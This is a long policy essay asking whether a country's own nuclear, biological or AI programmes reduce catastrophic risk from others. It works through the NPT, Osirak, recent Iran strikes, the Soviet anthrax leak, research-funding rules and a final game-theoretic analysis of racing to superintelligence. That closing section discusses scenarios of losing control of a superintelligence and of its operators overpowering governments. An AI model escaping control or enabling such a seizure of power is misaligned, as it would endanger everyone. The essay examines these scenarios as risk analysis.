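The treaty lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, which they had already tested. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, members can have civilian nuclear power, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many of the other members complain that the five have not kept this promise, which makes it awkward for the five to criticize other states.

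If inspectors find a problem, they report it to the agency's 35-country board. The board can declare a state in breach and refer it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Between 2006 and 2010, the council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme and required Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran kept enriching for most of the period that followed, though it accepted tight limits for some years under a 2015 agreement with six powers, all of them nuclear-armed except Germany.

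The treaty's five nuclear states are also the council's five permanent members, but the bomb did not give them this authority. The United Nations Charter gave the vetoes to the main victors of the war, and governments signed it in June 1945, three weeks before anyone had tested an atomic bomb.

One way to judge what nuclear weapons contributed is to ask whether a rich, well-armed country without them could have done the same thing. Such a country clearly could have carried out inspections, since the IAEA employs people from all over the world and their work, such as weighing uranium, doesn't require nuclear weapons. Export controls depend on making the equipment that a would-be nuclear state wants to buy. Canada, Japan and West Germany, all without nuclear weapons, were among the first seven members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates these controls. Sanctions depend on having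 banks and markets that the other side can't do without.

Security guarantees are different, because a promise of help from an ally without nuclear weapons may not reassure a country that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its European allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and this has probably kept several of them from building their own. When South Korea began working towards a bomb in the 1970s, American officials warned that this put the alliance at risk, and the South Korean government ratified the treaty and gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. South Korea stood to lose American troops, loans and trade as well as nuclear protection.

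This is the best evidence that owning nuclear weapons can restrain others. If the United States had renounced them in 1970 while the Soviet Union and China kept theirs, West Germany and Japan might well have reconsidered going without their own, and removing one arsenal would perhaps have produced two or three more. But the guarantees matter mainly because other countries also have nuclear weapons, so they would do much less if everybody had kept to a ban. They can also fail. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded twenty years later.

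*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compares the policies that states used to turn back nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2012. In its data, cooperative offers with lasting peacetime commitments most often led states to reverse course and carried little risk of backfiring. Coercion sometimes worked but often made further proliferation more likely. This does not show that a cooperative offer would have worked wherever coercion failed, because governments may save coercion for the most stubborn cases, which would make it look less effective than it is.

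Owners have not always tried to restrain others, and have sometimes given or sold them nuclear technology. The Soviet Union helped China extensively in the 1950s, and China later helped Pakistan. France helped Israel build the reactor that supplied its weapons programme, and in 1976 sold Iraq a reactor that Israel bombed five years later.

### Osirak

Force is the most direct way to stop a nuclear programme, and it does not require nuclear weapons. Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943, before anyone had a bomb. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons when they attacked each other's reactors. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, a year before Israel did, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr several times during the Iran-Iraq War.

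In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps explain on Good Authority, a political science site, that they had the idea of studying such attacks systematically after Israel bombed a Syrian plant in 2007. They then examined the consequences of these attacks in *Attacking the Atom*.

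*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including the attacks that never happened makes it possible to compare governments that went ahead with those that held back. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not explain the difference. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and they were willing to accept serious consequences for doing so. If the threat of retaliation seldom deters attackers, they have less need of a nuclear arsenal to protect them from it.

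It is harder to say whether such attacks work, because there are few cases and the programmes that get bombed are not typical. The most closely studied case is Israel's attack on Osirak in June 1981. The bombing itself was a complete success, with Israeli F-16s destroying the reactor before it started up. Israel attacked that early partly because a later strike might have caused a meltdown, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

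Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack and that the attack triggered one. Losing the reactor also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the attack Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme, and inspectors then spent years dismantling it while Iraq obstructed them.

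The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of fuel if it had tried to misuse it. This weakens the defence that Saddam Hussein might have wanted a bomb anyway and would have got one sooner with a working reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes it likely that Israel's strike led Iraq to replace a visible reactor of doubtful military purpose with a hidden weapons programme. Other attacks may not have this effect. According to a policy brief from the Belfer Center, bombing a research reactor may have very different consequences from bombing a state that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel.

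### Iran

Iran was that second kind of state. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three sites. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war and killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

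The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running at the time (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) contains the agency's own accounting. The agency's latest report, from 13 November, is confidential, but Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describe its contents. The table combines these accounts.

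| Item | What inspectors knew in June 2025 | What they knew by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three working enrichment plants | Running, under inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged; no access |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared but not yet visited | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, of which they had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and whereabouts unverified |
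| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |
| Bushehr power station | Under inspection | Inspected in September 2026 |

The missing uranium is the main worry. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent enriched, and getting there from 60 per cent is a short technical step. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stockpile probably survived the 2025 strikes. In February 2026 the agency used satellite images to observe vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

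The attacks therefore badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but they also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of what it had already enriched. A small hidden plant is now more dangerous than it would have been in 2025, because nobody outside Iran can say how much material could feed it. Supporters of the strikes could fairly reply that knowing where the uranium was would not have stopped Iran from using it. It took ten years to see where the Osirak attack had led, and it is too early to judge these attacks.

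Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war in June 2026. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Tehran would allow this only after a final deal. By November Iran was refusing to discuss inspections while the American president threatened further attacks. Iran also worried that information given to the agency might leak, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for details of its programme. Stalin's government similarly feared in 1946 that inspectors would help somebody choose targets.

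Israel and the United States both have nuclear weapons, but they did this damage with conventional ones. Their nuclear arsenals did not stop Iran from firing conventional missiles back at Israel throughout the twelve days of fighting in 2025.

### Making rivals' weapons safer

Nuclear states have sometimes tried to help one another make their arsenals less dangerous. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. They make a stolen bomb much less useful and stop a rogue officer from using a weapon. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union. The idea was probably the most useful part, since Soviet engineers could design their own locks. Giving them an American lock might also have taught them how to defeat it.

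In 1971 the two governments also agreed to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement required little trust, because each government would have wanted the other to know that an explosion was a mistake.

The largest effort came after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left nuclear weapons in four countries, some of which could barely pay their guards. Under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States paid to move warheads to Russia, dismantle missiles and secure nuclear material with better fences and locks. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected warehouse in Kazakhstan. This work may have done more to prevent a nuclear catastrophe than any threat made at the time.

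Experience with nuclear weapons helped American specialists in efforts to secure other countries' weapons, because they knew what a secure storage site should look like. But money and the other country's consent mattered more, and consent could be withdrawn. Russia ended most of the cooperation by the end of 2014, after its relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine. Pakistan accepted American equipment and training after 2001 but kept American experts away from its weapons.

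### Other countries' accidents

Without that consent, owning nuclear weapons gave a country hardly any control over the safety of another country's weapons program. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years and did not publicly admit what had happened until 1989. The United States had thousands of warheads in 1957, but it could not use them to get the cooling system repaired, or later to get a filter replaced at Sverdlovsk.

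An arsenal can also make a rival's accidents more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The Soviet Union kept such a system, and forces ready to respond to it, because American missiles could arrive within half an hour. The American weapons deterred a deliberate attack, but they also gave Soviet officers a reason to believe a false warning.

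Civilian reactors posed the same difficulty. Britain had owned nuclear weapons for more than 33 years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Rain brought radioactive caesium down on the Welsh hills, and some farmers there could not sell their sheep freely until 2012.

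## Biological weapons: giving them up did not stop another country's accident

The United States had been making biological weapons for 26 years when President Richard Nixon gave them up on 25 November 1969. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and it never did. Soviet leaders soon approved a much larger programme, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant at Sverdlovsk. There is little sign that American germ weapons had been restraining the Soviet programme, so there is little reason to think that Nixon lost a means of restraint by giving them up.

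### The decision of 1969

Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan reconstructed Nixon's decision in a 2009 case study for the National Defense University. By 1969 the army's chemical and biological programmes had become an embarrassment. A nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of the whole policy, and Nixon ordered one in May.

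The United States' options ranged from keeping a full arsenal to doing only defensive research. In between, it could have kept only the weapons meant to make soldiers ill without killing most of them, or given up its stocks but kept studying how to attack.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted to keep biological weapons as a deterrent. They thought an enemy would be less likely to use such weapons if the United States could retaliate with its own. This argument has some force, because a president without them might have to choose between a weak response and a nuclear one.

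Laird thought biological weapons would not deter an enemy. They take days to make anyone ill and depend on the wind, so an enemy planning a quick war would have had much more to fear from American bombers. Nixon agreed, and told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against it.

Officials also hoped to discourage others from developing biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States already had nuclear weapons, which most countries could not afford, so it had little to gain from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people and a lot to lose if others learned how to do it. American research would have shown them that biological weapons worked.

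The order that followed, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), treated chemical and biological weapons differently. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It would renounce all biological warfare, lethal or not, and limit its biological work to defensive research. Nixon's government therefore accepted retaliation in kind in principle, but doubted that it was worth much with biological weapons. It also did not assume that the Soviet Union would behave well, since the same order required the Central Intelligence Agency to keep monitoring other countries' biological programmes.

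### The convention and the Soviet expansion

In August 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier negotiations had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Americans and Soviets then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the resulting convention in April 1972.

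A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities for research, development and production. At least seven or eight plants were ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order. The whole programme was illegal from 1975, when the convention came into force.

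The purpose of the weapons is unclear. Most could not have reached the United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the targets would have been in Europe and China. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) stresses the attraction of new biotechnologies, which were then giving scientists much more control over microbes. A small group of senior scientists, generals and arms industry officials kept the programme going. None of these motives depended on the United States having germ weapons.

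### American disinformation

However, the United States may have encouraged the Soviet programme by pretending to have a secret one. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They kept this up after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

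In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this deception "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Bangor Daily News reported that, according to the book, Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so.

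Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with Soviet officials and with scientists from the programme. The Central Committee documents he had seen contain no reference to the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so this is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. He added that Soviet intelligence never worked out where in the United States the supposed programme was.

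These views are compatible if the false messages made the anthrax part of the programme bigger but did not cause the programme itself. That seems the most likely reading, because the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, when, by Leitenberg's account, no other country was.

### The release at Sverdlovsk

At Sverdlovsk, the machines ran for several hours after workers removed a clogged filter without replacing it. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, recorded 66 deaths. They started with a government list of 68 people whose families had received compensation, removed three whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

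Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, cite higher estimates of about 105 deaths, from witnesses, and as many as a thousand, from an article. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so nobody can be sure. But Meselson and colleagues also counted 66 grave markers in the part of the cemetery that the city had set aside for anthrax victims. A thousand deaths would have been very hard to hide from the families and doctors they interviewed.

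The cover-up probably increased the number of deaths. The army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the authorities might have saved more people if they had known. The wind carried the spores over the south of the city on 2 April, but doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. The average time from falling ill to death was three days. Meanwhile posters warned people about uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and officials at checkpoints burned meat coming into the city.

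### Would an American arsenal have prevented it?

If Nixon had sided with the Joint Chiefs and kept the weapons, he could have offered to give them up in exchange for inspections. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, so it had none left to trade. A tougher government might have kept them until the Soviet Union let inspectors in, and the inspectors might have got the Sverdlovsk plant closed. Giving up the weapons may also have made cheating more tempting, because a secret weapon is worth more to a country whose rival has given it up.

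The Soviet government would probably have refused this trade. Soviet governments resisted on-site inspection in almost every arms negotiation until the late 1980s. The Sverdlovsk plant also dates from soon after the Second World War, so it had operated for about twenty years while the United States had biological weapons. That gave the United States plenty of time to use its arsenal to threaten the Soviet government into closing the plant or to bargain for its closure, yet the plant stayed open.

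The disinformation campaign is a rough test of the same idea. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, Moscow heard that the United States still had an offensive programme, which is roughly what it would have heard if the Joint Chiefs had won the argument. The Central Committee approved the expansion a few months after the messages stopped. The belief that Americans had germ weapons plainly did not deter Soviet leaders and may have spurred them on, though a rumour is not the same as a known arsenal.

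Continuing the American programme would also have given Soviet scientists more to copy. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a forerunner in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had been extremely careless about publishing technical details. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Soviet bomblet that closely resembled one in declassified American documents. The US government reclassified many of those documents in 2001, after some had circulated for more than 35 years.

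Keeping American germ weapons might have deterred a Soviet attack, but nobody chose to release the spores, which escaped because a filter had not been replaced. Keeping the weapons would therefore almost certainly not have prevented the accident, unless Moscow had accepted inspectors in exchange for the United States giving them up, which was unlikely.

Nuclear weapons did not give the United States and Britain much leverage over the Soviet programme either. In October 1989 the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain and described the work. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

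In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme, but he left the officers who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, then dragged out the negotiations over access until they ended in 1996. American and European programmes had more success by paying to convert many of the civilian institutes, because the foreigners who came with the money could see what the scientists were doing. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

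### What renunciation did achieve

The American programme had been dangerous to its staff. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) cites medical records showing 423 infections in the programme between 1943 and 1969. Infections caught at Fort Detrick in Maryland killed three workers, in 1951, 1959 and 1964. Many of these accidents happened before modern safety equipment and vaccines were available, so a programme that continued into the 1970s would probably have had fewer. But by stopping production, the United States ruled out a leak from its own weapons plants like the one at Sverdlovsk.

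Renunciation also made the convention easier to negotiate. Nixon's order committed the United States to the principles of the British draft, and the country would have found it hard to ask others to ban weapons it was still making. Manheim and Lewis see a clear trend since then of large states moving away from pursuing biological weapons, which many scholars attribute partly to the norm against them. The trend is hard to check because any state that broke the convention would have kept it secret.

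The convention did at least make the Soviet programme illegal. When Bush and Thatcher complained to Gorbachev, they could accuse him of breaking a treaty, and he had to lie about it. Without the convention, he could have told them the programme was none of their business.

The United States still had the germs after it gave up the weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators concluded that the culprit was a scientist at an American defence laboratory who had taken a sample from work and grown more. No terrorist group had managed anything like it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and little trouble from the police, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 but infected no one.

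### Vaccines, detectors and suspicion

Nixon could renounce biological weapons without leaving Americans unprotected, because a country can make vaccines and detectors without keeping an arsenal. Detectors identify a germ in the air or in a patient's blood, so doctors can start the right treatment sooner. At Sverdlovsk, a reliable early test could have saved some of the days lost because the army kept silent.

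A vaccine had helped the Soviet Union contain an earlier accident. In 1971 the country tested a smallpox weapon on an island in the Aral Sea, and the virus infected someone on a passing ship, who carried it to a city on the shore. The authorities quarantined thousands of people, stopped all traffic in and out of the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. They only just prevented a large epidemic, and they were lucky that a good smallpox vaccine already existed.

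Nixon's order let American scientists go on studying the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where they needed to know what to defend against. To test whether a vaccine will protect soldiers, researchers have to expose vaccinated animals to the germ in roughly the form an enemy would use. An outsider could easily mistake this for weapons research. Officials can also present weapons work as defence, as those at the Sverdlovsk facility did in the early 1990s when they said that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine.

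A defensive programme can also create some of the danger it is meant to reduce. After the 2001 letters, the United States greatly expanded its research on germs that terrorists might use, so more people had the skills to grow them and there were more samples that could be lost or stolen. Manheim and Lewis argue that a large body of such research may pose a greater terrorist threat than the one it is intended to combat. Their argument rests on very few attacks, and a country with no defensive research would be helpless against a foreign release. But it is a good reason to keep the number of laboratories small.

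### Laboratory accidents since 1975

Manheim and Lewis list 71 events between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people or animals to a highly dangerous germ, or might easily have done so. They leave out infections that health workers caught from patients. The table sorts the events by their labels.

| Type of programme | Accidents and lapses | Deliberate acts, including alleged ones | Total |
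|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Defence against biological weapons | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Biological weapons | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Terrorists and criminals | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 65 | 6 | 71 |

Most of the accidents were small. Researchers pricked themselves with needles, dropped flasks, lost track of infected mice or worked with live germs they thought were dead. In many cases nobody fell ill. The deliberate acts include the Rhodesian government's alleged use of anthrax in the late 1970s, which may have infected thousands of people, and alleged tests on humans in Iraq and North Korea.

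These figures can't show which kind of programme is most dangerous, because secret weapons programmes don't publish their accidents. Most of the known events are from the United States, largely because campaigners and journalists there can demand official records. An anonymous survey in Belgium suggests how many infections go unreported. It covered laboratories of all kinds from 2007 to 2012 and found between 74 and 95 infections that nobody had reported publicly, compared with three that were already known. Dhawan and colleagues looked for leaks of any germ since 1901 and found 70, of which 56 caused cases in the wider community and 29 caused deaths.

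Manheim and Lewis's list includes a worldwide influenza outbreak that began in 1977, when a strain that had disappeared in the 1950s broke out in China and the Soviet Union. It infected millions of people. The virus was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer since then. Most people over about twenty had some immunity, and the illness was usually mild. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus had come from a laboratory, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect their cooperation with them.

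The most likely source is work on a live vaccine, although nobody has ruled out weapons research. If it was vaccine work, the Biological Weapons Convention did not prohibit it. A weapons ban covers only a small part of the work done in laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

### Limits on funding dangerous research

The United States is now trying to restrict some of that other research. Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger properties, some of which make it more dangerous. Supporters say such experiments help scientists prepare for natural epidemics. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, disagreed at the White House in May 2025, when the president signed an order against the most dangerous work. He said the research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one by accident.

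The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline, and in September Reason (2025) found signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets different rules for different kinds of work:

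1. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere.
2. They may fund research that might turn out to be dangerous only after an independent body has reviewed it.
3. They may not fund any life sciences research in countries that the government considers a concern, or by institutions or people abroad that it considers a concern.
4. They may fund other risky research abroad only after checking that the laboratory can supervise it properly.

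Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. This is a serious threat to American universities and to foreign laboratories that rely on American money, but it means little to those that another government funds. Even in the United States, an institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, and the government admits that stopping all such research would require a new law.

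Cutting off American funding to foreign laboratories could also make their work less safe, because the grants come with American safety conditions. A laboratory that loses its grant may continue the same experiments with fewer checks. However, some experiments are too expensive to run without the money. The policy probably lowers the risk from work that the United States paid for and has little effect on other research.

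At the end of July, the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects the NIH had already flagged as possibly dangerous would remain paused until detailed rules were ready. The announcement gave agencies 120 days to publish those rules, until mid-November 2026, but the policy itself allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

### Mirror life

Nobody has yet made a mirror organism. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that few natural predators could eat it. If it escaped, it might spread very widely.

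The scientists thought making a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away. They called on researchers not to try, and on funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

Renouncing mirror bacteria now would be much easier than renouncing biological weapons was in 1969. By then the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for four decades, and it had laboratories, as well as officers and scientists with careers to protect. No army has a stock of mirror bacteria and no company sells them. A country that promises not to make them also gives up no power over anyone else, because having the first one would not help it stop a second laboratory from making another, and would mainly show that laboratory that it could be done.

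The promise will become harder to keep as the technology improves. Chemists have good reasons to make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Each advance in making larger molecules may also make it easier to build a whole mirror cell. So scientists would need to agree on where to stop well before anyone is close to making a mirror organism, and the agreement would have to include countries that took no part in the original warning.

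The warning now has some official force in the United States, where a footnote to the July 2026 policy lists creating mirror organisms among the outcomes that make research too dangerous for federal funding. A privately funded laboratory, or a foreign one supported by its own government, could still try to create them. The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one that was made for peaceful research and then escaped.

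## When one country's ban lowers the total risk

The United States almost certainly lowered the total risk of a catastrophe when it gave up germ weapons in 1969. Giving up its nuclear weapons as well might have raised that risk, if West Germany and Japan had then started building their own.

### A test for one country

The test is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true probabilities. It needs three guesses:

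- *p* is the chance that the country's own programme causes a catastrophe.
- *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that somebody else's programme causes one if the country keeps building.
- *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that somebody else's programme causes one if the country stops.

If the country stops, the total risk is *q*<sub>1</sub>. If it keeps building, the world avoids a catastrophe only if the country's own programme and everyone else's all turn out safely. Assume that these outcomes are independent, so that a failure in one programme makes a failure elsewhere no more or less likely. The total risk is then:

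1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

A ban lowers the total risk if *q*<sub>1</sub> is smaller than this, which happens when:

*p* > (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

The difference *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub> is the preventive power the country gains by building. If it is zero, as it roughly was for American germ weapons, stopping lowers the total risk however small *p* is. The difference can also be negative, because a rival that no longer fears losing a race may slow down and take more care. Stopping would then lower the total risk even if the country's own programme were perfectly safe.

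In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence. Its leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten everyone's survival. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. They consider domination by China as bad as loss of control. Katzke and Futerman expect a government with these beliefs to build superintelligence.

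That prediction is right if building removes the Chinese risk entirely, but not if most of the risk remains. In the table, *p* is fixed at 10 per cent and *q*<sub>1</sub> at 20 per cent, while *q*<sub>0</sub> varies.

| What building does to the rival's risk | *q*<sub>0</sub> | A ban wins if *p* is above | Total risk if the country builds | Total risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 0% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
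| Reduces it a little | 15% | 5.9% | 23.5% | 20% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 20% | 0% | 28% | 20% |
| Increases it | 25% | Any value | 32.5% | 20% |

With these figures, building superintelligence is safer only if it reduces the risk of the Chinese project from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent. The United States would have to use its superintelligence to stop that project or make it less dangerous, and it might well be unable to.

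The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The American leaders in the example fear Chinese domination as much as human extinction, but somebody in Brazil might not. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The risk of extinction is then 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent, if the United States stops, and at least 10 per cent if it builds. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way when he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. A ban can therefore be good for humanity even if it seems bad to the government that has to adopt it.

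One country's ban lowers the total risk less when there are many developers. If five independent developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 22.6 per cent. If one withdraws, the total falls only to 18.5 per cent, and three would have to withdraw to bring it below 10 per cent.

AI developers' failures probably aren't independent, since the companies train similar systems by similar methods and may all overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, a single shared flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds the system. The total risk is then 5 per cent whether four developers are building or five, so one developer's withdrawal doesn't reduce it.

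### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The test treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of a race usually think the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) On this view, each country would do best by racing while the other holds back, and would rather race than be the only one holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

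Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is too dangerous for a country to gain by racing to build it, even if no other country races. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

| Outcome for a country | Value in the prisoner's dilemma | Value in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 10 |
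| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the trust dilemma figures come from Katzke and Futerman. Katzke and Futerman's printed table makes sense only if the column player's payoff is listed first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and there would be no dilemma.

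A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, because in either case neither country gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on how far they trust each other. If *r* is the chance that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 10*r* on average, and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. Holding back is better if *r* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a country could do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

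This comforting result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3 and everything else stayed the same, the country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. At 2.5, it would need to be two-thirds sure. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. This is true in that restraint would still be stable once both countries expected it, but they would find it much harder to reach that shared expectation.

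Holding back requires far more trust in their example of the United States and China than in their table. In the example, American leaders think building carries a 10 per cent risk of total loss and removes the danger from China, so they should hold back only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that China will too. The table requires less trust because racing is much more dangerous there. If 0 means losing everything and 10 means keeping everything, a lone racer's score of 2 amounts to an 80 per cent chance of losing everything.

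Katzke and Futerman give three reasons to think racing is very dangerous. They start from the racers' premise that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other, including one with nuclear weapons.

1. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it was too late. The United States could avoid such an attack only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. The project would be too big to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.
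2. AI would give one country such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, and its developers would then have little time to work out how to control it.
3. The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's government as well as foreign ones.

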